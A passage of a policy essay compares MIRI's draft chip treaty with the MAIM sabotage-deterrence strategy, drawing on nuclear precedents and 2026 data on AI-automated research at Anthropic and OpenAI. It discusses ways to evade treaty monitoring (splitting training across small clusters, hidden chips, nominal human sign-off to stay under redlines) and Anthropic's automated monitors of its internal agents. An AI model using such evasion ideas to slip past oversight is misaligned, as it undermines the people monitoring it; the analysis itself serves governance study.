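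Smaller clusters are more of a problem. The treaty text gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the size threshold, but the paper's timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A hidden cluster near the top of that range could complete a forbidden training run in about four months, so its owner might finish several runs before anyone found the cluster.

Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips need. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also limit how many chips the world produced in a year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the treaty.

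Compute consolidation means moving clusters above the threshold into declared facilities. The largest data centres would stay in place under private ownership, and inspectors would visit them. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would generally have to move the chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments might buy some of the chips or offer owners cheap electricity. Each country would update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, because someone might repair it.

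Inside the facilities, inspectors would try to check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. Chips constantly exchange data during large training runs but need to exchange far less to answer users' questions, so slow connections between groups of chips could permit ordinary use while making large-scale training impractical. Inspectors might also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. Much of this technology is immature, and if no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

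Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the treaty. They would need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power in member countries. A government that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

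### What people could still train

The agreement divides training runs by size. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. The Coalition Technical Body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, except for purposes the body had judged safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

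A stricter limit, 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training (further training of a finished model). By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many. Governments can't recall published weights, so the agreement lets people keep using those models but forbids large modifications.

Developers were already well past these limits when the limits were set. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, three and five times the ban's threshold. MIRI cites a 2025 estimate that about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the threshold, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. The computation used in frontier training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate by Sevilla and Roldán that Scher and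 colleagues cite, so the gap has probably widened since. Under the treaty, a company training a new frontier model would have to use less computation than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

The limits are low partly because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous AI, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. The authors also expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would yield a more capable model than it did in 2025. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but they limit computation because inspectors can measure it in advance.

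### What sixteen chips can do

The 16-chip line and the training limits are meant to work together. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so sixteen of them running at half that speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP would take roughly two weeks, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take roughly four years.

Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. Their agreement counts 8-bit operations in full, so a determined cheat could reach the thresholds in these shorter times. Someone with sixteen unmonitored H100s could cross the reporting threshold in about a week but would have to run them continuously for two years to reach the threshold for an outright ban. Few hobbyists would cross either threshold by accident, since individuals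 rarely own that many H100s.

The threshold for declaring clusters gives weaker protection against illegal post-training. Sixteen chips can reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days using 8-bit numbers, so a small group could make forbidden changes to an existing model without owning a cluster it had to declare.

Someone could also try to cheat by spreading one training run over many small clusters. A hundred clusters of sixteen chips each would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and, if they worked together perfectly, could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. To prevent this, the agreement counts chips as one cluster if they are linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on the same task. It also restricts research into methods that would let distant chips train a model efficiently.

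Scher and colleagues considered limits below 16 H100-equivalents, such as eight. But they think even a limit of 16 would be challenging to enforce, and smaller clusters are harder to find.

### Why the treaty also restricts research

These calculations assume that algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with a smaller training run each year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

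| Years of progress | Run matching 10²⁴ FLOP at the start | Cluster matching 16 H100s at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.07 |

After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do what sixteen did at the start. Soon after the fourth year, a developer could match the original 10²⁴ FLOP model with a training run too small to require reporting. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so one home computer could match the original sixteen-H100 threshold after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

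Slower progress would only delay this. If the required computation halved each year, one chip could do the work of sixteen after four years, and of about a thousand after ten. A treaty that lasts for decades therefore can't rely on limiting chips alone.

The paper also warns of sudden jumps in efficiency. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Another jump like that might come with little warning. Researchers could also develop a different kind of AI that needed far fewer chips from the outset, and chip limits would do little to stop it.

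The agreement therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into new ways of manufacturing AI chips and into more efficient chips, which would be easier to hide because they would use less electricity. The Coalition Technical Body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling, provided the work didn't advance AI's general abilities. This is narrower than the book's version, which restricted all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning.

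Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this might be manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier work. But a handful of people developing a new method on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice than a data centre. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

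The Coalition Technical Body would also test models from approved training runs. If models of the same size kept getting more capable, that would be evidence that algorithms were improving despite the ban, and the body could lower the limits. Its head could make an urgent change at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

### Reaching the treaty in stages

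Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch a six-stage path, which they describe as one possibility, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would begin tracking their chips and funding research on verification.

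They would then open secure lines between senior officials, tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of major training runs. Other countries could start making voluntary disclosures. In the third stage, the two governments would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking compliance, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. In the fifth, the world would prepare for superintelligence, including by working on alignment and on problems such as mass unemployment. Nobody would build superintelligence until the sixth stage.

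Nothing in the early stages stops a company from training a larger model, which is hard to reconcile with the argument for stopping soon. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses this in a note to its draft. It does not recommend smaller steps that leave AI development running, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues defend the gradual path because arms-control agreements have usually grown in stages and governments can begin before they have the will for a full ban.

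### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would deprive people of benefits from more capable AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. It could also expose secrets, since foreign inspectors would spend long periods inside data centres and see training code and data. To reduce that risk, they propose logging inspectors' access, banning them from taking data away, and using less intrusive checks at military and intelligence facilities. Other governments might see the lighter checks as unfair, or worry that a project could be hidden at those facilities.

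The treaty's proponents say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about it. They also admit that a government could abuse a system that gathers chips into a few places and keeps track of researchers. But they argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence that obeyed them. That danger arises only if somebody solves alignment, which the proponents consider unlikely on the current path, so the comparison should carry more weight with readers who are more optimistic about alignment than they are.

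Leaving chips in existence also shortens the warning of a breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks the agreement and races to superintelligence before others can respond. If states dismantled the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a government might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Under the November agreement, it could start with the data centres on its own soil. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning so that people can keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that monitoring and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

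Scher and colleagues are less confident about how long the plan would remain workable. They believed it would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but that new capabilities or development methods could undermine it. Even with the treaty in force, they write, leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

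## Which nuclear strategy each proposal descends from

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), and the chip treaty would put a dangerous technology under international control, as Bernard Baruch proposed in 1946. Strategies that share a name or an aim can still work differently, though, and neither paper describes its ancestry as simply as these resemblances suggest. Tracing MAIM to MAD and the treaty to the Baruch Plan would also seem to favour MAIM, since the superpowers never fought a nuclear war under MAD and never adopted the Baruch Plan.

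### What the authors claim

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAD in two ways. In their introduction, they define it as the principle that any use of nuclear weapons would bring a response in kind, which is close to the usual definition. When they introduce MAIM, they write that nuclear states came to accept that a bold attempt to dominate the others risked provoking a pre-emptive strike. That makes MAD sound a lot like MAIM, but under MAD a pre-emptive strike is suicidal because the other side can still fire back. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that MAIM would not replace MAD, so the superpowers would be vulnerable to each other's saboteurs as well as each other's missiles.

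Deterrence is only one part of the sabotage proposal, which gives its strategy as a whole a different set of precedents. One of its tables sorts policies into low, medium and high control, and the proposal recommends the medium option in every row. In the row for historical weapons proposals, the medium option is the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and monitors the destruction of stockpiles. The low option is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and the high option is the Baruch Plan.

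The high-control column groups policies by how much control they involve, so it is weak evidence that any two of them work alike. It also contains a pause in AI development, which supports the idea that a chip treaty is a new Baruch Plan, and an American Manhattan Project for AI, which is nearly the opposite of a pause.

Elsewhere, Hendrycks and colleagues connect the Baruch Plan with the cooperative version of the monopoly strategy, which they call a "CERN for AI" after the European particle-physics laboratory. They don't connect it with a moratorium. The comparison fits because the 1946 plan would have let dangerous work continue under a single owner, whereas a chip treaty would stop large training runs everywhere.

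Scher and colleagues cite many precedents for their proposed treaty, but neither its fifteen articles nor the commentary on them mentions the Baruch Plan or the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The preamble follows the NPT's. For the limits on training, they cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. They take their short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They compare the monitoring of chips to IAEA safeguards, the checks by which the agency confirms that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their closest precedent to the Baruch Plan is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default and which they cite in support of restricting research.

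The treaty may still owe something to the Baruch Plan despite the omission. Scher and colleagues say they cite precedents to show that governments can agree to a measure, not that the measure will work. A plan that governments never adopted can't show that, however similar it is. Comparing how the two arrangements operate is a better test of whether one descends from the other.

### Five arrangements compared

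The last row of the table concerns whether each arrangement leaves countries exposed to attack or tries to end the exposure.

| | Baruch Plan | MAD | NPT with IAEA | MAIM | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Uranium and thorium, plants that make bomb material, research on explosives | The use of nuclear weapons | The spread of nuclear weapons, and nuclear material in states without them | Bids for AI dominance, above all intelligence recursion | AI chips, large training runs and some research |
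| Who holds the dangerous assets | An international authority | Each nuclear state | Governments and companies, under inspection; five states keep their bombs | Governments and companies | Existing owners, in monitored facilities |
| What triggers a response | Any of five offences, such as running a dangerous project without a licence | A nuclear attack | Diverted material or undeclared nuclear work | A project that a rival considers too dangerous, before it succeeds | Evidence of forbidden training, hidden chips or banned research |
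| Who responds | The United Nations, with no veto over punishment | The state under attack | The IAEA's board, then the Security Council, where five states have vetoes | Any rival able to sabotage the project | The United States and China together, or a single member as a last resort |
| Does vulnerability remain? | No, since no country would have bombs | Yes for cities, no for the weapons that would retaliate | Yes, since five states stay armed | Yes, for data centres | Yes for data centres, but nobody would face a superintelligence |

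### Retaliation and prevention

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it has harmed anyone. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical".

Strategists usually call an attack pre-emptive if it forestalls an enemy attack that is about to begin, and preventive if it stops the enemy from gaining the means to attack later. Hendrycks and colleagues use both words in describing MAIM, and their conclusion also mentions a "retaliatory response". "Preventive" fits best, since a rival that is still training an AI is not about to attack anyone with it. The distinction would be less clear near the end of an intelligence recursion, when superintelligence might be only weeks away.

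The difference in timing makes MAIM's threats easier to believe. Retaliation may bring a ruined country no benefit, whereas sabotaging an AI project removes a danger that the saboteur still faces. But the saboteur gets this benefit even if it doesn't first issue a threat and wait for an answer, so it may prefer to attack early, while retaliation can only follow an attack.

The trigger for a response is also less clear under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. If several rivals are capable of sabotage, a state has to keep its project within what the most nervous of them will tolerate.

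MAIM would leave data centres exposed and keep cities out of danger, whereas under MAD the superpowers shielded their missiles and left their cities exposed.

MAD deters by threatening punishment, while MAIM deters mostly by denial, since a government considering a bid for dominance would expect it to fail. MAIM relies on punishment only at the top of its escalation ladder, where a state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

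### The preventive-strike debates of 1945 to 1964

A closer ancestor of MAIM is preventive action, which means using force or sabotage to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have. To explain why a state might attack a rival's data centres, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposals against the Soviet Union in the 1940s and American deliberations about China's bomb in the early 1960s.

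Hendrycks and Khoja also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that a state may attack a rising rival even when a peaceful bargain would leave both better off, because the rival can't commit to not exploiting its strength later. They apply the same reasoning to AI, and doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

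The idea is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country make atomic weapons unless the two were firmly allied. If any other country started, he wrote, the United States would destroy its capacity to make them before it became a threat.

Russell's position was more conditional than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest when they write that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948, he mostly urged the Western powers to offer the Soviet Union a place in an international system that would control atomic weapons, and to threaten war if it refused. He expected Moscow to give in but was prepared for war if it didn't, and in a private letter of 1948 he judged that war would be worthwhile even if the Soviet army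 overran Western Europe. He later denied having held such views, then admitted to them in a BBC interview in 1959. His position has elements of both lineages, because he wanted to use the threat of preventive war to obtain the kind of international control that Baruch was offering.

American officials went on debating preventive war into the 1950s. In April 1950, eight months after the first Soviet test, the policy paper NSC-68 rejected a surprise attack on the grounds that many Americans would find it repugnant and that the Soviet Union could still overrun most of Europe and Asia afterward. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly argued for starting a war to force other countries into peace, and the administration disowned his speech. Days later, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy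 the Soviet atomic sites within a week. Dwight Eisenhower's administration formally ruled out preventive war at the end of 1954.

China's nuclear programme revived the question, in a debate that the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson later reconstructed from declassified records. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to stop the programme, from infiltration and sabotage to a blockade, air raids and a tactical nuclear strike. The list looks a lot like MAIM's escalation ladder. In July President John Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

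State Department planners argued in 1964 that an attack would set China back by only a few years, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify attacking. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. The bomb used uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected, which showed that they had misunderstood the programme the Joint Chiefs had considered bombing.

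In both cases a government with a strong motive and powerful weapons held back. MAIM's supporters can reply that a rival's superintelligence would matter far more than a few Chinese bombs, and that a cyberattack is easier to hide than an air raid. They could add that a delay of a few years might be valuable, since Hendrycks and Khoja expect to need MAIM only until states can agree on something more stable. Incomplete intelligence is a harder problem for them to dismiss, because saboteurs need to know what they are attacking.

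The American cases also differ from MAIM in who would attack whom. The United States already had the bomb and considered stopping other countries from getting it. Under MAIM, a state that is behind has to be able to stop the leader. The equivalent in 1944 would have been Soviet spies at Los Alamos wrecking the American project instead of copying its designs.

A wartime sabotage operation is a closer precedent. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment in occupied Norway at the Vemork plant, which made heavy water that German physicists needed for a reactor. The Allies feared that Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb. But Britain and Germany were already at war, so the raid didn't risk starting one.

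### Where the chip treaty resembles the NPT and where it resembles Baruch

On ownership, the MIRI agreement is much closer to the NPT than to the Baruch Plan, because owners would keep their chips and inspectors would check how they used them. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities using over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. They would use tamper-proof cameras in data centres too. Hendrycks and colleagues also borrow from the IAEA, recommending similar cameras to catch chip smugglers.

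The consultants who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report would have objected to this arrangement, because data centres pose the same difficulty for inspectors as national atomic plants: the same chips can answer users' questions or train a new model. Scher and colleagues address part of this difficulty with a legal presumption. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, other members may presume that it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says the work is for. This spares inspectors from judging the developer's motives, as international ownership would have done in 1946. But inspectors must first find out what the chips are doing.

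The MIRI agreement is closer to the Baruch Plan than to the NPT in whom it would bind. The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China would have to obey the same ban on large training runs as everyone else. Scher and colleagues say the agreement's members must promise more than the NPT's members do, because they believe that even one superintelligence anywhere could be catastrophic. The NPT survived four more states becoming nuclear powers, but by this reasoning the chip treaty couldn't survive one comparable failure.

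Scher and colleagues also share Baruch's insistence on swift enforcement. Their treaty would give a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Once the Executive Council ordered a short-notice inspection, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

On the veto, however, the November agreement follows Gromyko's position, since the United States and China could each block an inspection. The earlier draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was closer to Baruch's because it relied on majority votes. A veto under the November agreement still would not fully protect a violator, because other members could act alone as a last resort.

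The agreement also draws on treaties that the table leaves out. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 as precedents for how their coalition would work. Under these treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles, each side checked on the other without an international agency.

These treaties were made under mutual assured destruction (MAD), and both proposals draw on another from the same period, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues take from it the idea that rivals should agree not to shield themselves from attack, while Scher and colleagues take the promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance. The United States later left the ABM Treaty and then, in 2019, the INF Treaty.

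The superpowers could tolerate a little cheating under these treaties, because a country that hid a few dozen missiles would still have faced devastating retaliation if it had used them. Members of a chip treaty could tolerate much less, since a single hidden project might produce a superintelligence that nobody could resist. This is why Scher and colleagues combine the methods of arms control with a ban almost as sweeping as Baruch's.

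### What the simple pedigree gets right

MAIM inherits an important feature of MAD, the mutual threat. Groves wanted to destroy foreign atomic plants but did not want American ones to be open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want every AI power to accept that its rivals can stop it. Like the theorists of MAD, they assume that leaders are rational and believe that a balance can hold without a common authority.

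MAIM's purpose is also closer to MAD's. American officials kept their plans against China secret because they were considering an actual attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want everyone to know about the threat of sabotage so that states rarely have to carry it out. They hope that the kind of attack Groves described will work as a deterrent if the threat is mutual and public.

The case for linking the chip treaty to the Baruch Plan is also stronger than the treaty proposal's footnotes suggest. Both plans control a scarce physical input, uranium or chips, and both also restrict research. Scher and colleagues mention several ways to discourage countries from leaving the treaty, including moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. The consultants in 1946 likewise thought carefully about which countries should host the dangerous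 nuclear plants.

Scher and colleagues imagine that, if the treaty succeeded, a globally monitored project might eventually build superintelligence. That project would resemble the Atomic Development Authority much more than the treaty does. So would the jointly supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues hope will end the standoff.

The simple lineage captures the main choice between the proposals, which is whether to rely on threats between rivals or on common rules, but it is a poor guide to whether either would work. The long peace under MAD can't show how a government would react if a rival sabotaged a project that had not yet hurt anyone. The Baruch Plan's failure is limited evidence against a treaty that gives both leading powers a veto and lets their companies keep their chips. But the treaty's supporters can't simply cite the NPT's record instead, because the NPT let the strongest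 states keep the weapons they already had.

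## Whether a dangerous project can be detected and stopped in time

A government that wants to stop a rival's project has to find it, work out what it is for, decide to act, and do something effective before the project succeeds. Saboteurs under MAIM and countries enforcing a chip treaty would both have to do this, but they would be watching for different things.

### What each strategy has to observe

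Under MAIM, states tolerate one another's large data centres and frontier models, but act when a rival approaches an intelligence recursion. They therefore need to know what is happening inside buildings that may also serve ordinary customers. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would look for hidden chips, forbidden training runs and forbidden research. These violations should appear well before a superintelligence does, which gives inspectors more time, but they can be much smaller than the projects MAIM is meant to stop.

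A site's electricity use gives a rough sense of how easy it is to detect. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling can roughly double that. A site with 100,000 H100s would therefore need about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. A site with 1,000 would need about 1.4 megawatts, as many ordinary industrial buildings do, and sixteen chips would use about as much as eighteen or nineteen homes. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centres, which is convincing for the largest site but much less so for the other two. Yet 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days.

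Scher and colleagues therefore want data on power consumption and tips from whistleblowers as well as satellite images and inspections. They point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the world's supply. If the world's supply grew tenfold, 10,000 hidden chips would be a tenth as large a share but could train a forbidden model just as quickly. In 2025 they thought large secret government facilities probably didn't exist yet.

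Forbidden research would be even harder to find, and governments would rely heavily on interviewing researchers. They could also look for signs of it in the training runs of medium-sized models. Developers of these models would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This wouldn't catch a group that kept its discovery to itself until it was ready to leave the treaty.

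### The dispute over a redline

MAIM's critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage, or recognise the trigger when it occurred. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with a nuclear attack, which is a single unmistakable event. An AI developer can take many small steps towards superintelligence, none alarming enough to justify sabotage. Strategists call this "salami slicing".

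In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the draft treaty, gives three conditions for a workable redline. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, other states must be able to monitor the line, and they must be able to communicate it clearly. He thinks MAIM has trouble meeting all three, and that monitoring is the hardest. AI models tend to improve at many things together, so a company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it means to. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can add abilities after testing it, so a foreign government would have trouble judging its capabilities from a distance.

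States could instead draw the line earlier, at training any model capable of automating AI research. But they might then have to object to nearly every new frontier model, and Hendrycks and colleagues want ordinary AI progress to continue. Abecassis would draw the line even earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because other states could monitor those.

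Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable redline and that deterrence can work without a precise one, as it does against cyberattacks on the American power grid. They note that laws use words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. Governments could clarify their redlines in regular talks, and if talks failed, mild sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds another example. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that nobody would fire.

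These examples are good evidence that a state can be vague about how it will respond. They are weaker evidence about detection, because a national blackout is obvious and air forces routinely track aircraft near their borders. A government can't respond to a recursion it doesn't know has started, however well it has communicated its redline.

MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state that can't see violations without inspections can't credibly threaten sabotage. A state that already had good spies could make the threat based on what they found, but only while AI companies remained easy to spy on.

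### How long a recursion would last

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Abecassis the objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. They answer that it would take months to years by most projections. Abecassis also objects, more modestly, that waiting until automated researchers are at work means acting about as late as possible, even if the recursion then takes months.

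The two sides disagree less about how long a dangerous project would take than this exchange suggests. Scher and colleagues, including Abecassis, write that AI systems doing AI research could produce a substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years".

How long it takes depends on how much research remains and how much faster AI systems can do it. As a rough guide, one can divide the years of work left at the ordinary pace by the speed-up:

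| Research left at the ordinary pace | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| 5 years | 6 months | 18 days |
| 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |

Hendrycks and colleagues use a tenfold speed-up in their example, which gives rivals months in every row. Abecassis's objection depends on a much larger speed-up or a project that is already close to its goal, and neither seems impossible. The speed-up is unlikely to stay constant. It would grow if each generation of AI were better at designing the next, and shrink if the AI researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments. If it grew, most of the time rivals had to respond would come early, when the signs were weakest.

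Rivals would also lose some of that time detecting the recursion and deciding what it meant. Suppose a recursion took six months, spies needed two months to notice it, and analysts and political leaders spent another two arguing about how to interpret it. Saboteurs would have two months left, and might need more than one attempt.

Delaney thinks MAIM is most useful when AI progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is too fast, it may take rivals by surprise. If it is slow enough for them to keep up, nobody gains a decisive lead and there is less reason for sabotage. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could still catch China unprepared, though such a breakthrough would surprise him given how steady progress has been.

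Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as a redline. In that case, they say, inspections could help states commit to earlier redlines with more room for error. Earlier redlines would ease the problem of speed, but MAIM would then depend on inspections, which its simplest version does not require.

### How far AI research was automated by September 2026

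In September 2026 two leading AI companies published evidence on how close they were to a recursion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated its own research on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

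Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5, where an AI would, on its own, identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

OpenAI announced earlier in the month that it had an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and giving pieces of the work to several agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It cautions that OpenAI's headline figure measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

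Neither company had crossed the redline, because Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as fully autonomous research. But the figures show why critics worry about salami slicing. Anthropic went from less than 1% to 26% in six months, and it is hard to pick a day when a foreign government could have said the company had gone too far.

The word "autonomous" is also a problem, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still supervised it. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it says this system will work under human supervision. OpenAI could reach that goal without crossing a redline that requires full autonomy. A government could also stay within the redline by keeping a few people to approve whatever the AI proposed. A better redline might depend on how much AI was speeding up research, but outsiders would find this harder to measure than whether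 people were still involved.

Most of the acceleration could also come late. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, automating 26% of the work would make research about 1.35 times as fast. Automating 50% would make it twice as fast, 90% ten times as fast, and 99% a hundred times as fast. These figures are simplified, because AI-led work takes time and AI also helps with the work that people lead. Even so, a rival who saw automation rise steadily from 26% to 80% might conclude that little had changed, shortly before the pace increased sharply.

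The treaty also becomes harder to verify once a model can substantially automate AI research, because inspectors then have to monitor its use as well as new training. Otherwise, Scher and colleagues warned in 2025, the model could run on chips approved for ordinary use and discover more efficient algorithms that would make up for the limits on hardware. They judged that existing models could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That looks less certain after Anthropic's figures, although the company was assessing itself, and the figures show how it divides the work, not how much faster the work gets done.

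Inspectors who had to monitor use would have a lot to check. Anthropic said publicly that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at around 50 of them. Even with full access to its own agents, Anthropic leaves almost all the checking to software, so foreign inspectors would have to trust that software or use their own.

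### What an intelligence service could see

Anthropic compiled its figures from internal work records, including messages on Slack, an office chat service. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether the AI agents running there are improving Claude or writing software for a bank.

A spy who could read the same messages might reach a similar estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues think a capable intelligence service could get into most AI companies' communications without much trouble, and they would prefer that governments not make this much harder. For now, this probably gives MAIM's supporters a reasonable answer to the question of whether a dangerous project could be detected. It is less reassuring about a secret government project, whose staff would presumably be more careful about what they wrote down.

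Wildeford and Delaney note that a rival may know a project exists but be unable to tell how dangerous its AI is. In his later review, Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence agencies might therefore follow American work closely and still not see why it mattered.

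Some of what an intelligence service would want to know is now public. Anthropic says Claude drives over a quarter of its research and development, and it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI said the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the leading companies. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

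Such openness would help rivals tell ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. But these disclosures are voluntary, and a state making such a bid would have strong reason to stop them. China might also give little weight to American evaluators' reports on an American company.

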